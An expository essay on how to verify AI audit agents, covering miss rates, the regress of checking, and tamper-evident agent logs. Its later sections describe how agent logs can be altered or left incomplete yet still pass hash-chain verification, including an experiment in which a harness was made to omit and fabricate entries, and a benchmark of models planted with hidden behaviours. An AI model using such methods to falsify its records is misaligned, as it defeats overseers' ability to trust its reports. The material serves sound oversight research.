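# Checking an AI auditor: when evidence about its process adds assurance and when it only moves the question of trust

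## What an AI audit agent does, and what counts as evidence about its work

An audit examines records, processes or systems against stated criteria, on behalf of people who cannot do this themselves. It gives them assurance, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) defines as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. An AI audit agent is an AI system that plans and carries out audit steps, such as reading records and testing them against criteria, and reports its findings. The auditee is the organisation, process or AI system under audit.

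Automated auditing is much older than language models. In 1989, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Halper developed a system at AT&T Bell Laboratories that monitored and analysed the company's billing data. Such systems mostly run tests that auditors have programmed, whereas an AI audit agent chooses many of its own steps. Anyone who relies on its report therefore has some reason to ask how well it chose those steps and carried them out.

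### From the records to the report

An AI audit agent starts from a population, meaning every item within the audit's scope, and criteria for what counts as a fault. It fetches the documents behind an item, extracts and compares the data it needs, and drafts a finding. Thomas Mackenzie, KPMG's US audit chief technology officer, described the sequence for business expenses in an interview with Adam Zaki of the trade publication CFO. An agent in Clara, KPMG's audit platform, picks out the expenses that need testing, takes in the source documents electronically, extracts the data, tests the dates and amounts, and produces the workpaper, the auditor's written record of the test. A human auditor then reviews the outcome.

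Designs differ in how much work they leave to the language model. In *AUDITFLOW* (2026), a system for verifying financial filings, agents choose what to inspect, while deterministic software retrieves the facts and runs the numerical checks. That should make arithmetic errors rare, but the agent can still fail to inspect the item that matters.

Part of the appeal of audit agents is that they can test every item, while human auditors usually test a sample. Testing every item prevents faults from being missed because nobody looked, but an agent can still look at a faulty item and wrongly clear it. Mackenzie compared sampling to dropping a bucket in a river, and he overstated the benefit of full testing when he told Zaki that it is like placing a filter across the river: "You catch everything that flows through."

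*TRACE* (2026) gives an example of how that happens, using an agent that processes invoices rather than auditing them. The agent handles a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm, finds a purchase order for the same amount, and concludes that the match criterion holds. But the supplier database has returned a flag indicating that this supplier requires a procurement review, and the purchase order lists procurement approval as pending. The agent ignores the flag because its written procedure does not require it to check that field for invoices under $50,000. The procedure is out of date; current policy requires a review above $25,000. The amounts do match, so a check of the agent's arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

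### Evidence about the matter and evidence about the audit

First-order evidence is about the matter being audited, such as an invoice and the delivery record it should match. Second-order evidence is about how well the auditor did the work, such as a log of the agent's steps or the result of rechecking its verdicts. An audit file can contain a lot of one and very little of the other. For example, scans of every invoice an agent flagged are good first-order evidence about those invoices, but they show almost nothing about how the agent treated the invoices it cleared.

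The distinction also appears in work on logging. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records of what AI agents do. In its design, a monitoring component checks whether the stored records are intact and complete, and reports the results. The paper calls these reports "secondary evidence" and cautions that they do not prove semantic correctness. The conclusions in a complete, unaltered log can still be wrong.

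Two more terms help distinguish strong second-order evidence from weak. The underlying record is the original document or data on which a verdict should rest, not the agent's extract or summary of it. Re-performance means repeating an audit step from the underlying record, without relying on the first result. Suppose an agent misreads a scanned invoice for £42,000 as £4,200 and matches it to an order for £4,200. A reviewer who compares the agent's extract with the order will agree with the agent, but one who opens the scan will see that the invoice is for £42,000.

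### An example in numbers

In an example with invented figures, a company's audit agent matches 50,000 supplier invoices a month to purchase orders and delivery records, which accountants call three-way matching. Of these invoices, 500 are faulty, such as duplicates or bills for goods that never arrived. The agent flags 1,000 invoices and clears the other 49,000.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
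| Flagged | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Cleared | 50 | 48,950 | 49,000 |
| Total | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

The miss rate is the share of real faults that the auditor fails to report, here 50 out of 500, or 10%. The false-flag rate is the share of sound items that the auditor wrongly reports as faulty, here 550 out of 49,500, or about 1.1%. Neither figure means much alone, since an agent that flagged every invoice would have a miss rate of zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) therefore want reports to give detection and false flags together wherever someone has measured them. They make this recommendation in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, which proposes a protocol for grading the independence of AI audits.

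The company in the example doesn't know that the miss rate is 10%. Suppose staff check all 1,000 flagged invoices and find that 450 are faulty and 550 are sound. They can now estimate the false-flag rate fairly well, because the great majority of the 50,000 invoices are presumably sound and missed faults would hardly change the denominator. But they have learned almost nothing about the miss rate. With 450 confirmed faults and a miss rate of *m*, the number of missed faults is 450 × *m* / (1 − *m*). That is 50 missed faults if the miss rate is 10% and 450 if it is 50%, but the company would see the same results in both cases: 1,000 flags, 450 of them confirmed, and 49,000 invoices cleared.

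Among the cleared invoices that someone relies on, about one in 980 is faulty in the first case and about one in 109 in the second. False flags tend to be discovered because somebody has to deal with them, but no one has a particular reason to look for missed faults among the cleared invoices.

### Four kinds of second-order evidence

A process record is the log of what the agent opened, called, computed and concluded. In *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a framework that scores AI agents from such logs, the record includes the user's request, the prompt that reached the model, the tools it selected with their arguments and responses, and the final answer.

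A second automated auditor reviews the first agent's verdicts or repeats its tests. Its main weakness is correlated misses, where both auditors miss the same faults more often than if their errors were independent.

In a human sample, people select some of the agent's verdicts and repeat the tests against the underlying records. The sample provides evidence about the miss rate only if it includes items the agent cleared, of which there are 49,000 in the invoice example.

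Planted faults are known faults that someone adds to the audited items to see whether the auditor reports them. Because their number is known, the share that goes unreported directly estimates the auditor's miss rate, at least for faults of that type.

### Audit agents in use

Financial audit has gone furthest in adopting these systems. KPMG (2025) announced agents for expense vouching, which means tracing a recorded expense to its supporting document, and for searching for liabilities that a company has failed to record. The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) reports a larger trial in 2026, in which KPMG ran more than 100 agents over the financial statements of an unnamed FTSE 250 company, in parallel with a conventional audit. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work and drafted conclusions. Staff set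 the objectives, checked the work periodically and challenged the results. KPMG did not rely on any of the agents' work when it signed off the accounts.

KPMG's head of UK audit, Cath Burnet, said that the agents went deeper than the human team in several cases and sometimes asked better questions. She also said that a human had to step in when an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. As evidence of how the agents worked, she pointed to the log, which records their interactions with documents down to individual characters and timestamps. This is all KPMG's own account, and the report gives no figure for what the agents missed. A parallel audit is a good opportunity to get one, since every fault found only by the human team is a known miss.

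The Paypers' *EY rolls out agentic AI in global and MENA audit practice* describes a deployment across 160,000 audit engagements, and EY expects the technology to support all audit activities from end to end by 2028. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *EY introduceert grootschalige agentic AI bij accountantscontrole* (2026) adds that the engagements span more than 150 countries and territories and involve 130,000 staff. These figures don't show how much of the testing the agents do or how well they do it. Firms themselves may not know how well the agents perform. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the UK's accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, which found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

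According to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to test advanced AI agents in next phase for audits*, KPMG also planned to pilot "orchestration agents" that oversee other AI tools, choosing an agent for each task and launching the next steps. This oversight is closer to scheduling than to checking. An orchestration agent that never re-performs a test adds little evidence about whether the test's result is correct.

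Researchers also use agents to audit AI models. *AuditBench* (2026) is a benchmark for "investigator agents", which use various tools and question a target model over many turns to find hidden or unintended behaviour. Each of its 56 target models has one of 14 hidden behaviours planted in it, so the researchers know the right answer and can count the misses. They found that a tool that can produce accurate hypotheses about the hidden behaviour does not necessarily help, because the agent may not use it effectively. For audit agents generally, testing the tools separately is therefore a poor substitute for testing the agent that uses them.

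### Practitioners who want to audit the auditing agents

Some people who receive agent-assisted audits have begun to ask for evidence about the agents. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that helps a person search for failures in a conversational shopping assistant. A Scenario Generator proposes messages that might provoke a bad answer, a Detector flags possible failures in the transcript, and a Report Generator drafts the write-up. In the study, 71 students worked for 12 minutes with these agents and 12 minutes without them. The average share of a student's messages that provoked a failure was 4.0% without the agents and 14.2% with them.

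The students relied heavily on what the agents produced. The Detector flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, and in 264 of those the student recorded the same type of failure as the Detector. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. Yet they counted only 51 of the 310 messages as successful attacks. The Detector may have flagged too many exchanges, as some students complained, though the two counts may not measure quite the same thing. The study can't show which explanation is right, because success was based on the student's final judgment and nobody scored the conversations independently, a limitation that Park and colleagues acknowledge.

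They then showed the resulting records to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce. The practitioners wanted to scrutinise the auditing agents as well as the shopping assistant. They asked how recent the Scenario Generator's strategies were, whether these covered current techniques for getting around a model's restrictions, and why the agent had suggested particular messages. One worried that generated messages "converge upon averages" and so leave unusual behaviour untested. Another concern was that a model auditing another model may reproduce its own blind spots. In this study, the agents and the shopping assistant all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

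Four interviewees from one industry cannot show how common this wish is, but the study's best argument for it does not depend on how many people were interviewed. Park and colleagues point out that when repeated audits find fewer failures, the audited system may have improved, the Detector may have changed, or the attack generator may have become outdated. Similarly, if the agent in the invoice example flags 700 invoices next month instead of 1,000, the suppliers may have become more careful or the agent may have become worse, and the report alone cannot show which.

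Any check on the agent is itself work that somebody could ask to have checked, so asking for more evidence does not guarantee progress. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that one should ask which property the evidence supports, by which mechanism, under which trust assumptions and against which threat, rather than whether the evidence is verifiable in general. For the company with 49,000 cleared invoices, the property that matters most is the miss rate. Re-performing all 49,000 matches by hand would nearly settle it, but would cost about as much as doing without the agent. A long log that nobody compares with the invoices might be cheap but leave every miss rate from 10% to 50% as plausible as before. Extra evidence is worth gathering only if it changes what a reader may believe about the cleared invoices by enough to justify its cost.

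## The regress argument and what could stop it

A check on an audit agent produces another report, for instance that a reviewer went through the log and found nothing wrong. Someone can then ask who checked the reviewer, and can repeat the question for every answer. The Roman satirist Juvenal asked it about guardians. In *AI auditing AI*, an opinion piece about public-sector technology, Shark asks it about AI systems that audit other AI systems. He suggests that humans must remain in the loop at some point, or that a third level of AI might check the second. Neither suggestion ends the questioning by itself, because a human verdict is also a report and a third level of AI would also need to be checked.

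### The argument and its three versions

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A report deserves reliance only if its author is known to be reliable.
2. The way to learn whether an author is reliable is to have somebody check the author's work.
3. The checker's result is itself a report, so it too deserves reliance only if its author is known to be reliable.
4. Therefore every check needs another check, and no finite number of checks is enough.

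The conclusion follows from the steps, but two of them are weaker than they look. Step 1 treats reliability as something a reader either knows or doesn't, ignoring degrees of confidence. Step 2 leaves out the possibility of directly checking what the auditor's report describes.

People who raise the argument can also mean different things by it. In the sceptical version, no check ever justifies relying on anything. In the practical version, checks may work in principle, but each takes as much effort as the work it checks. In the strategic version, every checker has some reason to shirk or to please whoever is paying, so a longer chain only adds checkers with bad incentives. An answer to one version may not answer the others. For example, a check that takes little effort would answer the practical version even if the checker had every reason to approve bad work.

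### The sceptical version

Philosophers call this version the regress of justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional view is that a person is justified in believing something only if they have adequate reasons. If every reason needs a further reason, it is hard to see how justification could begin.

Philosophers have given three classical replies to the regress argument. Foundationalists hold that the chain of reasons stops at beliefs that can support others without needing support themselves, such as those that come from plain perception. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another, as answers in a crossword do. Infinitists accept an endless chain as harmless, provided that a further reason is available whenever someone asks for one.

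All three have rough counterparts in auditing. Two audit agents that confirm each other's verdicts offer mutual support, which is worth something if either could easily have disagreed, but much less if they tend to miss the same faults. A firm that promises another review whenever a client asks for one offers an endless chain of reviews. But a company that must decide on Friday whether to pay its suppliers can rely only on the reviews finished by then, so its chain stops at the last of those.

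Re-performance from the underlying record most resembles the foundationalist's stopping point. In the earlier example of the misread scan, a reviewer who opens the scan can see the agent's error without needing an opinion on the agent's reliability or anyone else's report about it. Step 2 of the argument leaves out this way to support a verdict.

The stopping point is still fallible. The supplier may have forged the invoice, a warehouse worker may have signed for goods that never arrived, and the reviewer may misread the figure too. The criterion may also be wrong, as it was when the consulting firm's invoice was tested under an out-of-date procedure. Anyone who repeated the test by following that procedure would have made the same mistake.

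A sceptic will say the record therefore needs checking too. Sometimes it does, but the doubts are now of a different kind. Someone who doubts the delivery note can count the stock or telephone the supplier, and both provide new information about the goods. Most foundationalists today require only that a stopping point give real support when there is no specific reason for doubt, not that it be infallible. Anyone who requires infallibility must also reject human audits and their own reading of the invoices. So the sceptical version of the regress argument gives no reason to distrust an AI audit agent in particular.

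### When a direct check makes evidence about the process redundant

Philosophers call evidence about how well somebody reasoned "higher-order evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines it as evidence that bears on a believer's rational capacities, epistemic performance or evidential situation. According to *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, a survey of the field, the label comes from Kelly's work on disagreement between peers, while Feldman wrote of "second-order" evidence. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, says the term can mean either evidence about whether certain ways of responding to one's evidence are reliable or evidence about which opinions one's evidence supports. Most higher-order evidence about an audit agent concerns reliability.

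The encyclopedia's entry uses a standard example in which Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel. She works out that she does, then realises that at her altitude she may be short of oxygen, which can impair a pilot's reasoning without her noticing. Many epistemologists think she should now be less confident about the fuel, although she has learned nothing new about the tank. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye asks whether a detective should likewise become less confident if, after correctly concluding from fingerprints and testimony that John is the murderer, the detective is reminded that he hasn't slept for days.

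Aisha and the detective have only their own reasoning to go on, which is why its quality matters so much. Suppose instead that a controller on the ground, with plenty of oxygen and the same figures, repeats Aisha's calculation and gets the same answer. Her shortage of oxygen now hardly bears on whether the plane has enough fuel. Statisticians would say that the controller's check screens off the evidence about Aisha's state of mind. For an invoice, the condition is

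P(faulty | re-check, log) = P(faulty | re-check).

In words, once someone knows the result of the re-check, the agent's log no longer changes the probability that the invoice is faulty.

Strictly, this holds only if the re-check is perfect. In the running example, about one in 980 of the cleared invoices is faulty. Suppose the log shows that the agent never opened the delivery records for one batch. Its clearances in that batch are then no evidence that the invoices are sound, and the chance of a fault returns to the 1% for invoices in general. A reviewer now re-performs the match on one of these invoices and finds it sound. If the reviewer catches 95% of faults, regardless of what the agent did, the chance of a fault falls to about one in 2,000. Without the log's evidence of the skipped check, it would have fallen to about one in 19,600. The remaining risk is therefore about ten times higher,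 but still so small that few companies would act on it.

The log is also redundant only for the invoices that someone has re-checked. For the rest, it may be the only sign that something went wrong. Re-checking some invoices can support a conclusion about the others, but only if the reviewer chose them in a way that justifies generalizing.

### What a clean result is worth

Step 1 of the regress argument requires that a report's author be *known* to be reliable. A check can lower the chance of a bad audit without meeting that requirement, and we can calculate the reduction with Bayes' rule.

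Call one complete pass by the agent, such as its work on a month's invoices, an audit run. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of runs are defective, in the sense that nobody should rely on their verdicts. A process check, such as an automated review of the log, wrongly flags 5% of sound runs. If it flags a share *d* of the defective ones, then

P(defective | clean result) = 0.10 × (1 − *d*) / [0.10 × (1 − *d*) + 0.90 × 0.95].

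The table compares two checks over 1,000 runs: one that flags 80% of defective runs, and one that shares the agent's blind spots and flags only 20%.

| | Check flags 80% of defective runs | Check flags 20% of defective runs |
|---|---|---|
| Defective runs flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Sound runs flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Defective runs passed as clean | 20 | 80 |
| Sound runs passed as clean | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of a defect after a clean result | 2.3% | 8.6% |
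| Chance of a defect after a flag | 64% | 31% |

A clean result lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to 2.3% with the better check, but only to 8.6% with the check that shares the agent's blind spots. A flag from the worse check is still fairly informative, since it triples the chance of a defect, so the check has some value for a company that acts on flags. But most runs come back clean, and a clean result from this check should reassure a reader very little.

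If the reader doesn't know which check the company is using and thinks the two equally likely, a clean result lowers the chance of a defect to about 5.5%. So a check that nobody has checked can still add assurance, contrary to the sceptical version of the argument. The reader needs some grounds for thinking that the check might work, but these can fall well short of knowledge.

The same numbers show the limits of a further level of checking. Someone who investigates the process check can tell the reader whether the right figure is 2.3% or 8.6%. This matters because a reader who assumes the better check when the company has the worse one will understate the risk almost fourfold. But investigating the check does not find any of the 20 or 80 defective runs that the check passed. To reduce their number, someone has to improve the agent, improve the check or look at the invoices.

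It is also hard to judge a check by how often it raises a flag. The worse check flags 65 runs in 1,000, and the better check would flag the same number if only 2% of runs were defective. Investigating every flag would help only a little, because it would find 20 real defects with the worse check and 16 with the better one. To tell these cases apart, a company needs to try the check on runs it already knows are defective.

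### The practical version

Whether a check takes as much work as the original task depends partly on the finding being checked. When an agent reports that two invoices are duplicates, a clerk can compare them and confirm it in a minute, even though finding the pair meant comparing thousands. But to confirm that a cleared invoice has no fault, a reviewer has to repeat the whole match. The practical version of the regress argument is therefore mostly wrong about flagged invoices but mostly right about cleared ones, where the missed faults are.

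The usual response to the regress is to re-perform only a share of the work. If people re-perform 2% of the 50,000 matches, they do 1,000. If a second group re-performs 2% of those, it does 20, and a third group would have less than one match to do. At that rate, even an endless chain of checks would add fewer than 1,021 matches in total, though a small sample gives weaker evidence than full re-performance.

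Suppose the agent costs 10p per invoice and a person costs £5. The agent's work for the month then costs £5,000, and so does re-performing 1,000 matches by hand. The check costs as much as the work, as the practical version claims, and covers only a fiftieth of it. The company may still find the check a bargain, because matching every invoice by hand would cost £250,000 and missed faults cost money too. Those are the costs to compare it with, rather than the agent's price. If agents become cheaper, human checks will look more expensive by comparison but will be just as useful.

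Shark lists the computing power needed to run AI systems in parallel among the drawbacks of AI auditors. For a task like matching invoices, however, this computing power will often cost much less than human staff, so a second agent is tempting whether or not it catches what the first one missed.

### The strategic version

In his economics prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Leonid Hurwicz (2007) takes Juvenal's question to suggest an infinite regress, since each level of guardians needs guarding. He notes that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Fewer guardians are needed if each watches several others, but their capacity may run out.

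He answers by distinguishing the game that the rules describe from what he calls the true game, in which players can also break the rules. Enforcement succeeds when the consequences in the true game make breaking the rules less attractive than keeping them. A chain of checkers can therefore end with someone nobody guards, so long as that person does better by doing the job honestly than by neglecting it.

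Hurwicz gives several examples of how the regress can stop. Some enforcement needs no guardian, such as car park devices that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by an unauthorised exit. Some depends on people he calls intervenors, whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the standing or power to discourage it in others. Voters can remove a corrupt supervisor, which gives the next one a reason to behave. Guards can also watch each other in a circle, where guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2.

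Hurwicz's most instructive case is an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Adding more supervisors of the same sort would only have added people to share the money. Unelected higher judicial officials broke up the arrangement with a sting operation. Hurwicz thinks it reasonable to believe that they acted from self-interest, because the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

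Some of these devices carry over to audit agents better than others. A payment system that rejects any invoice number it has already paid works rather like the car park device, at least for simple duplicates. A company's owners could play the part of the voters, but they can punish only the misses that come to light. Hurwicz himself says the circle of guards works only if watching produces truthful behaviour, which is in doubt here. The sting carries over best, with a planted fault as its counterpart. The economist David Rahman later built a formal model of monitoring the monitor around a similar idea.

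There may also be more than one stable outcome. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, reviews Hurwicz's account and suggests an alternative based on curb sets. A curb set is a set of strategies that players have no reason to leave as long as they expect everyone else to stay within it. On this view, people's expectations of one another can matter as much as the formal rules. Reviewers may review carefully if they expect others to, but a habit of signing off without looking could sustain itself in the same way.

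The strategic version is about motives, and for an audit agent these are mainly the motives of the people around it. The vendor wants to sell the agent, the audit firm wants to keep the client, and the auditee's managers usually want a clean report. Better incentives for all of them would help against shirking and collusion but would do less about an honest blind spot. In the consulting firm's case, for example, the agent applied an outdated threshold, which didn't require anyone to be corrupt.

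### Tertiary monitoring and the Andersen peer review

Auditors faced this problem after the collapse of Enron, the American energy company, in 2001. In *Lessons for China and other Developing Economies from the Crisis in US Auditing*, Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi discussed what such scandals meant for continuous assurance, in which software produces audit results as events occur or shortly afterwards. They warned that it might be even more susceptible than conventional auditing to fraud in which managers and compliant auditors collude. They proposed keeping a log file of the audit, which would allow "an audit of the audit" and so deter collusion. The log would also preserve a record when a company changed auditors.

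*Restoring Auditor Credibility* (2004), by the same three researchers, calls this tertiary monitoring, a further layer of oversight above the company's own controls and the audit. The log would be read-only, so auditors could not later alter its record of their work. Part of the paper's case for this monitoring is that a peer review had already checked Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and given it a favourable report.

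The Andersen review added another level to the regress but very little assurance. The large American accounting firms reviewed one another at the time, much like Hurwicz's circle of guards, so each had some reason to be lenient with a firm that might later review it. Readers learn little from a favourable opinion if it is likely whether or not the audits are good. A read-only log would have given the reviewers better evidence without giving them a stronger reason to use it.

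Alles and colleagues also report that a random audit of 100 Chinese state-owned enterprises in December 1999 found that 81 had reported false assets and 89 had reported false profits. Accounting firms had previously given 62 of the 100 clean opinions. Since only 11 of the enterprises had no false profits, at least 51 of the 62 with clean opinions did. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from a newspaper and the earlier opinions may have covered different years. The second audit was also just another report, but its findings were about particular assets and profits, so others could test them, whereas a favourable peer review mostly expresses confidence in how a firm works.

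Their account of Chinese regulation shows the regress argument being used in politics. In December 2001 the securities regulator announced that companies seeking new domestic listings would need a second audit by an international firm. Local audit firms apparently used Andersen's failure to argue against the rule. In February the regulator limited the rule to offerings above $36 million and accepted any second auditor that it and the finance ministry recognised as familiar with international standards. Andersen's failure had shown that being foreign did not make an auditor trustworthy, which was a good reason to ask how the second auditors would work but not to require fewer second audits.

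### The charge of ritual

Michael Power of the London School of Economics, who wrote *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), gave the best-known account of how checking can become disconnected from what it is supposed to check. In work published from 1994 onwards, he described auditing as the "control of control", meaning that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems for controlling its own work and paid less attention to the work itself. A case study of his research, published by the REF, the British government's assessment of university research, says that easily auditable risks received more attention than difficult and complex ones, and that many practitioners now speak of a "box-ticking" approach. Even Maltby's critique, *There is no such thing as audit society*, begins by acknowledging how far Power's terms have spread beyond accounting.

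The same thing could happen with an audit agent. The agent produces a log, a reviewer signs a form confirming that the log exists and is complete, and a committee notes that the reviewer has signed. Everyone has followed the procedure, but nobody has opened an invoice. In the Bayesian example, a pure ritual is a check that flags defective runs no more often than sound ones. If it flags 5% of each, a clean result leaves the chance of a defect at 10%, where it started. The reader may well be worse off than with no check, because a signed form is likely to inspire some confidence anyway.

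The charge is serious, but it applies only to some checks. A check gives the reader evidence about the audit if a bad audit would probably have changed the check's result, and it is useful to the company if somebody would then have acted. One way to investigate both conditions for a particular check is to ask when it last found a problem and what happened next. Power's general account is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't show what the answers are for the company with 49,000 cleared invoices.

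Defenders can also say that a check may improve conduct even when readers learn little from its result, because people take more care when they expect a review. Alles and colleagues rely partly on this effect when they argue for logging. It is plausible for audit staff and the firms that employ them. With an AI audit agent, the effect has to work through those people. The prospect of a review may lead a firm to test its agent more thoroughly before using it, but it will not by itself stop the agent from misreading a scan.

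## What a record of the agent's process can and cannot show

A reviewer can learn a good deal about what an agent did by reading its log, but very little by only confirming that the log exists. How much the reviewer learns from reading it depends on who wrote each entry and when the entry became hard to change.

### One invoice, entry by entry

An AI audit agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The model only produces text. The harness runs the tools the model calls, returns the results to it and usually writes the log.

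The table follows the earlier example, in which the agent misreads a scanned invoice for £42,000 as £4,200 and matches it to an order for £4,200.

| Event | Who can record it | What a reader can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sets up the agent | The company | Which tools and rules the agent had | Whether it used them |
| The agent requests the scan | The document store and the harness | The store sent the file | Whether the agent read every page |
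| Software extracts the amount | The harness | The software returned £4,200 | Whether the scan shows £4,200 |
| The agent compares the amount with the order | The harness | The two figures were equal | Whether both were right |
| The agent clears the invoice | The harness | The agent gave this verdict | Whether the verdict is correct |

Only the request for the scan is recorded by a second party. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes having more than one party keep records. The user's system records instructions and approvals, the agent records its decisions, and each outside service records requests as it received them, not as the agent reported them. A shared identifier links the records.

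When only the harness writes the record, accidental gaps can go unnoticed. Dai and colleagues found such a gap in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks that accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had this kind of gap or a similar one. Every entry in those records was true, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second log outside the harness. Across five harnesses, only 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

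A reader of a finished log may want to know whether anyone altered it, whether it covers the whole population, whether the agent carried out each step and whether its conclusions were right. A log can pass one of these tests and fail another. An unaltered log may leave out a subsidiary's invoices, a complete one may list a check that never took place, and an agent that carried out every step may still have wrongly cleared the £42,000 invoice.

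### Whether anyone altered the record

The usual protection against alteration is a hash chain. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one character of the file changes. Each entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later edits entry 200, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 201.

A person who controls the whole log can get round this by recalculating every fingerprint from entry 200 onwards. The new chain is consistent, so exposing the change requires someone outside to hold a fingerprint of the original. In a practice called witnessing, the company sends the latest fingerprint at fixed intervals to an outside party, who can't read the entries from it but can later use it to show that the chain has changed. If the witness receives a fingerprint every hour on the hour, the operator has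 until 11:00 to rewrite a 10:02 entry unnoticed.

Attestation covers what happens before the witness is involved. The agent's software runs inside a protected part of a processor, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the code and configuration it loaded. The code then signs each record with a key that only it can use, so the provider can't write a record by hand and pass it off as the agent's. According to Kuehlewind and Birkholz, attestation shows whether a record is authentic, while an outside log shows whether it existed as claimed.

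Ghanem and Al-Bander turn these mechanisms into a four-level scale of evidence, one of three scales in their protocol for grading an audit's independence. They define each level by the strongest adversary that the evidence can withstand.

| Level | Evidence | Tampering it exposes | Tampering it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own narrative | None | All of it |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The agent's changes to its own record | Changes by the operator, host or provider |
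| 2 | Logs whose fingerprints an outside witness holds | Also later rewriting by the operator, host or provider | Records that the provider fabricates before the witness receives a fingerprint |
| 3 | Records produced inside attested execution | Also that fabrication | A compromise of the attestation hardware |

An audit's level is that of the least protected record on which its opinion rests. The level does not depend on how detailed the log is. A log that captures an agent's interactions with documents down to individual characters, like the one KPMG described, might belong at any of the top three levels, depending on who could have changed it. The read-only audit log that Alles and colleagues proposed in 2004 would need an outside witness before a sceptical reader could be sure it had stayed read-only.

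Few agent systems rank high on this scale. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. Three keep an append-only log, but it is written by the same software that runs the agent. The other thirteen don't keep even that. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a model from a second vendor agreed on 15 of the 16. *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed a range of approaches to agent logging and found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two. The EU's AI Act won't necessarily change this. It will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, from December 2027 for many uses, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it does not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

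Perfect protection against tampering preserves a log as it was written, even if it was written falsely. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of a harness called aider, then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified on all 28. Attestation would help detect a secretly modified harness, because the hardware would identify different code. It would not reveal the gaps in SWE-agent's record, which came from the released software running as published. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a similar case, in which a package of safety rules silently loaded only some of its rules, so a statement that the package ran would have been true even though rules were missing.

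Careful readers often miss alterations to a log. Dai and colleagues tested this with 115 records, altering each in one place. Of three language models, the one that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. A flag from the model is therefore worth following up, but the absence of one adds little assurance. If one record in ten had been altered, a record the model didn't flag would still have about a 5.6% chance of being altered. The researchers made their changes with some care, so clumsier tampering might be easier to spot.

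### Whether it covers the whole population

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between protection and coverage with a constructed case. A firm claims that a person approved every external email that its agent sent with an attachment in March. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It contains three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account.

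Auditing standards distinguish occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened, from completeness, which means that the record contains every event. Signatures and hash chains mainly provide evidence about the entries someone supplied. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a log written only by the audited party cannot establish that every action complied. The proof compares two histories. In the first, every email had approval. In the second, the agent sent one more email without approval and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both, so a reader who must never be wrong cannot confirm the claim from the log alone. One unapproved email is enough to refute the claim, provided the record of approvals is complete for the period.

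However, the proof is about certainty, which few readers need. A reader can still learn something from a self-written log if they have good reason to think omissions are rare, though that reason has to come from outside the log. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, an unchecked process check could lower the chance of a defective audit run.

The better remedy is a second record, written by something other than the harness. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and compared it with the harness's log. Entries found only in the ledger had been omitted from the log, and entries found only in the log had been fabricated. On runs with a model they had not used before, and with their rules fixed beforehand, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Having a second writer mattered more than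 the reader's skill, but the comparison had to be mechanical, because giving language models the ledger along with the log barely changed how often they identified the fault in a run.

The company with 50,000 invoices can similarly check the agent's log against a list that the agent doesn't write, such as the mailroom's register of invoices received. A clerk or a simple program can confirm that the log contains every invoice in the register and no others. This takes little work and would reveal if a subsidiary's invoices were missing from the log, but it would not show whether the agent read each invoice to the end.

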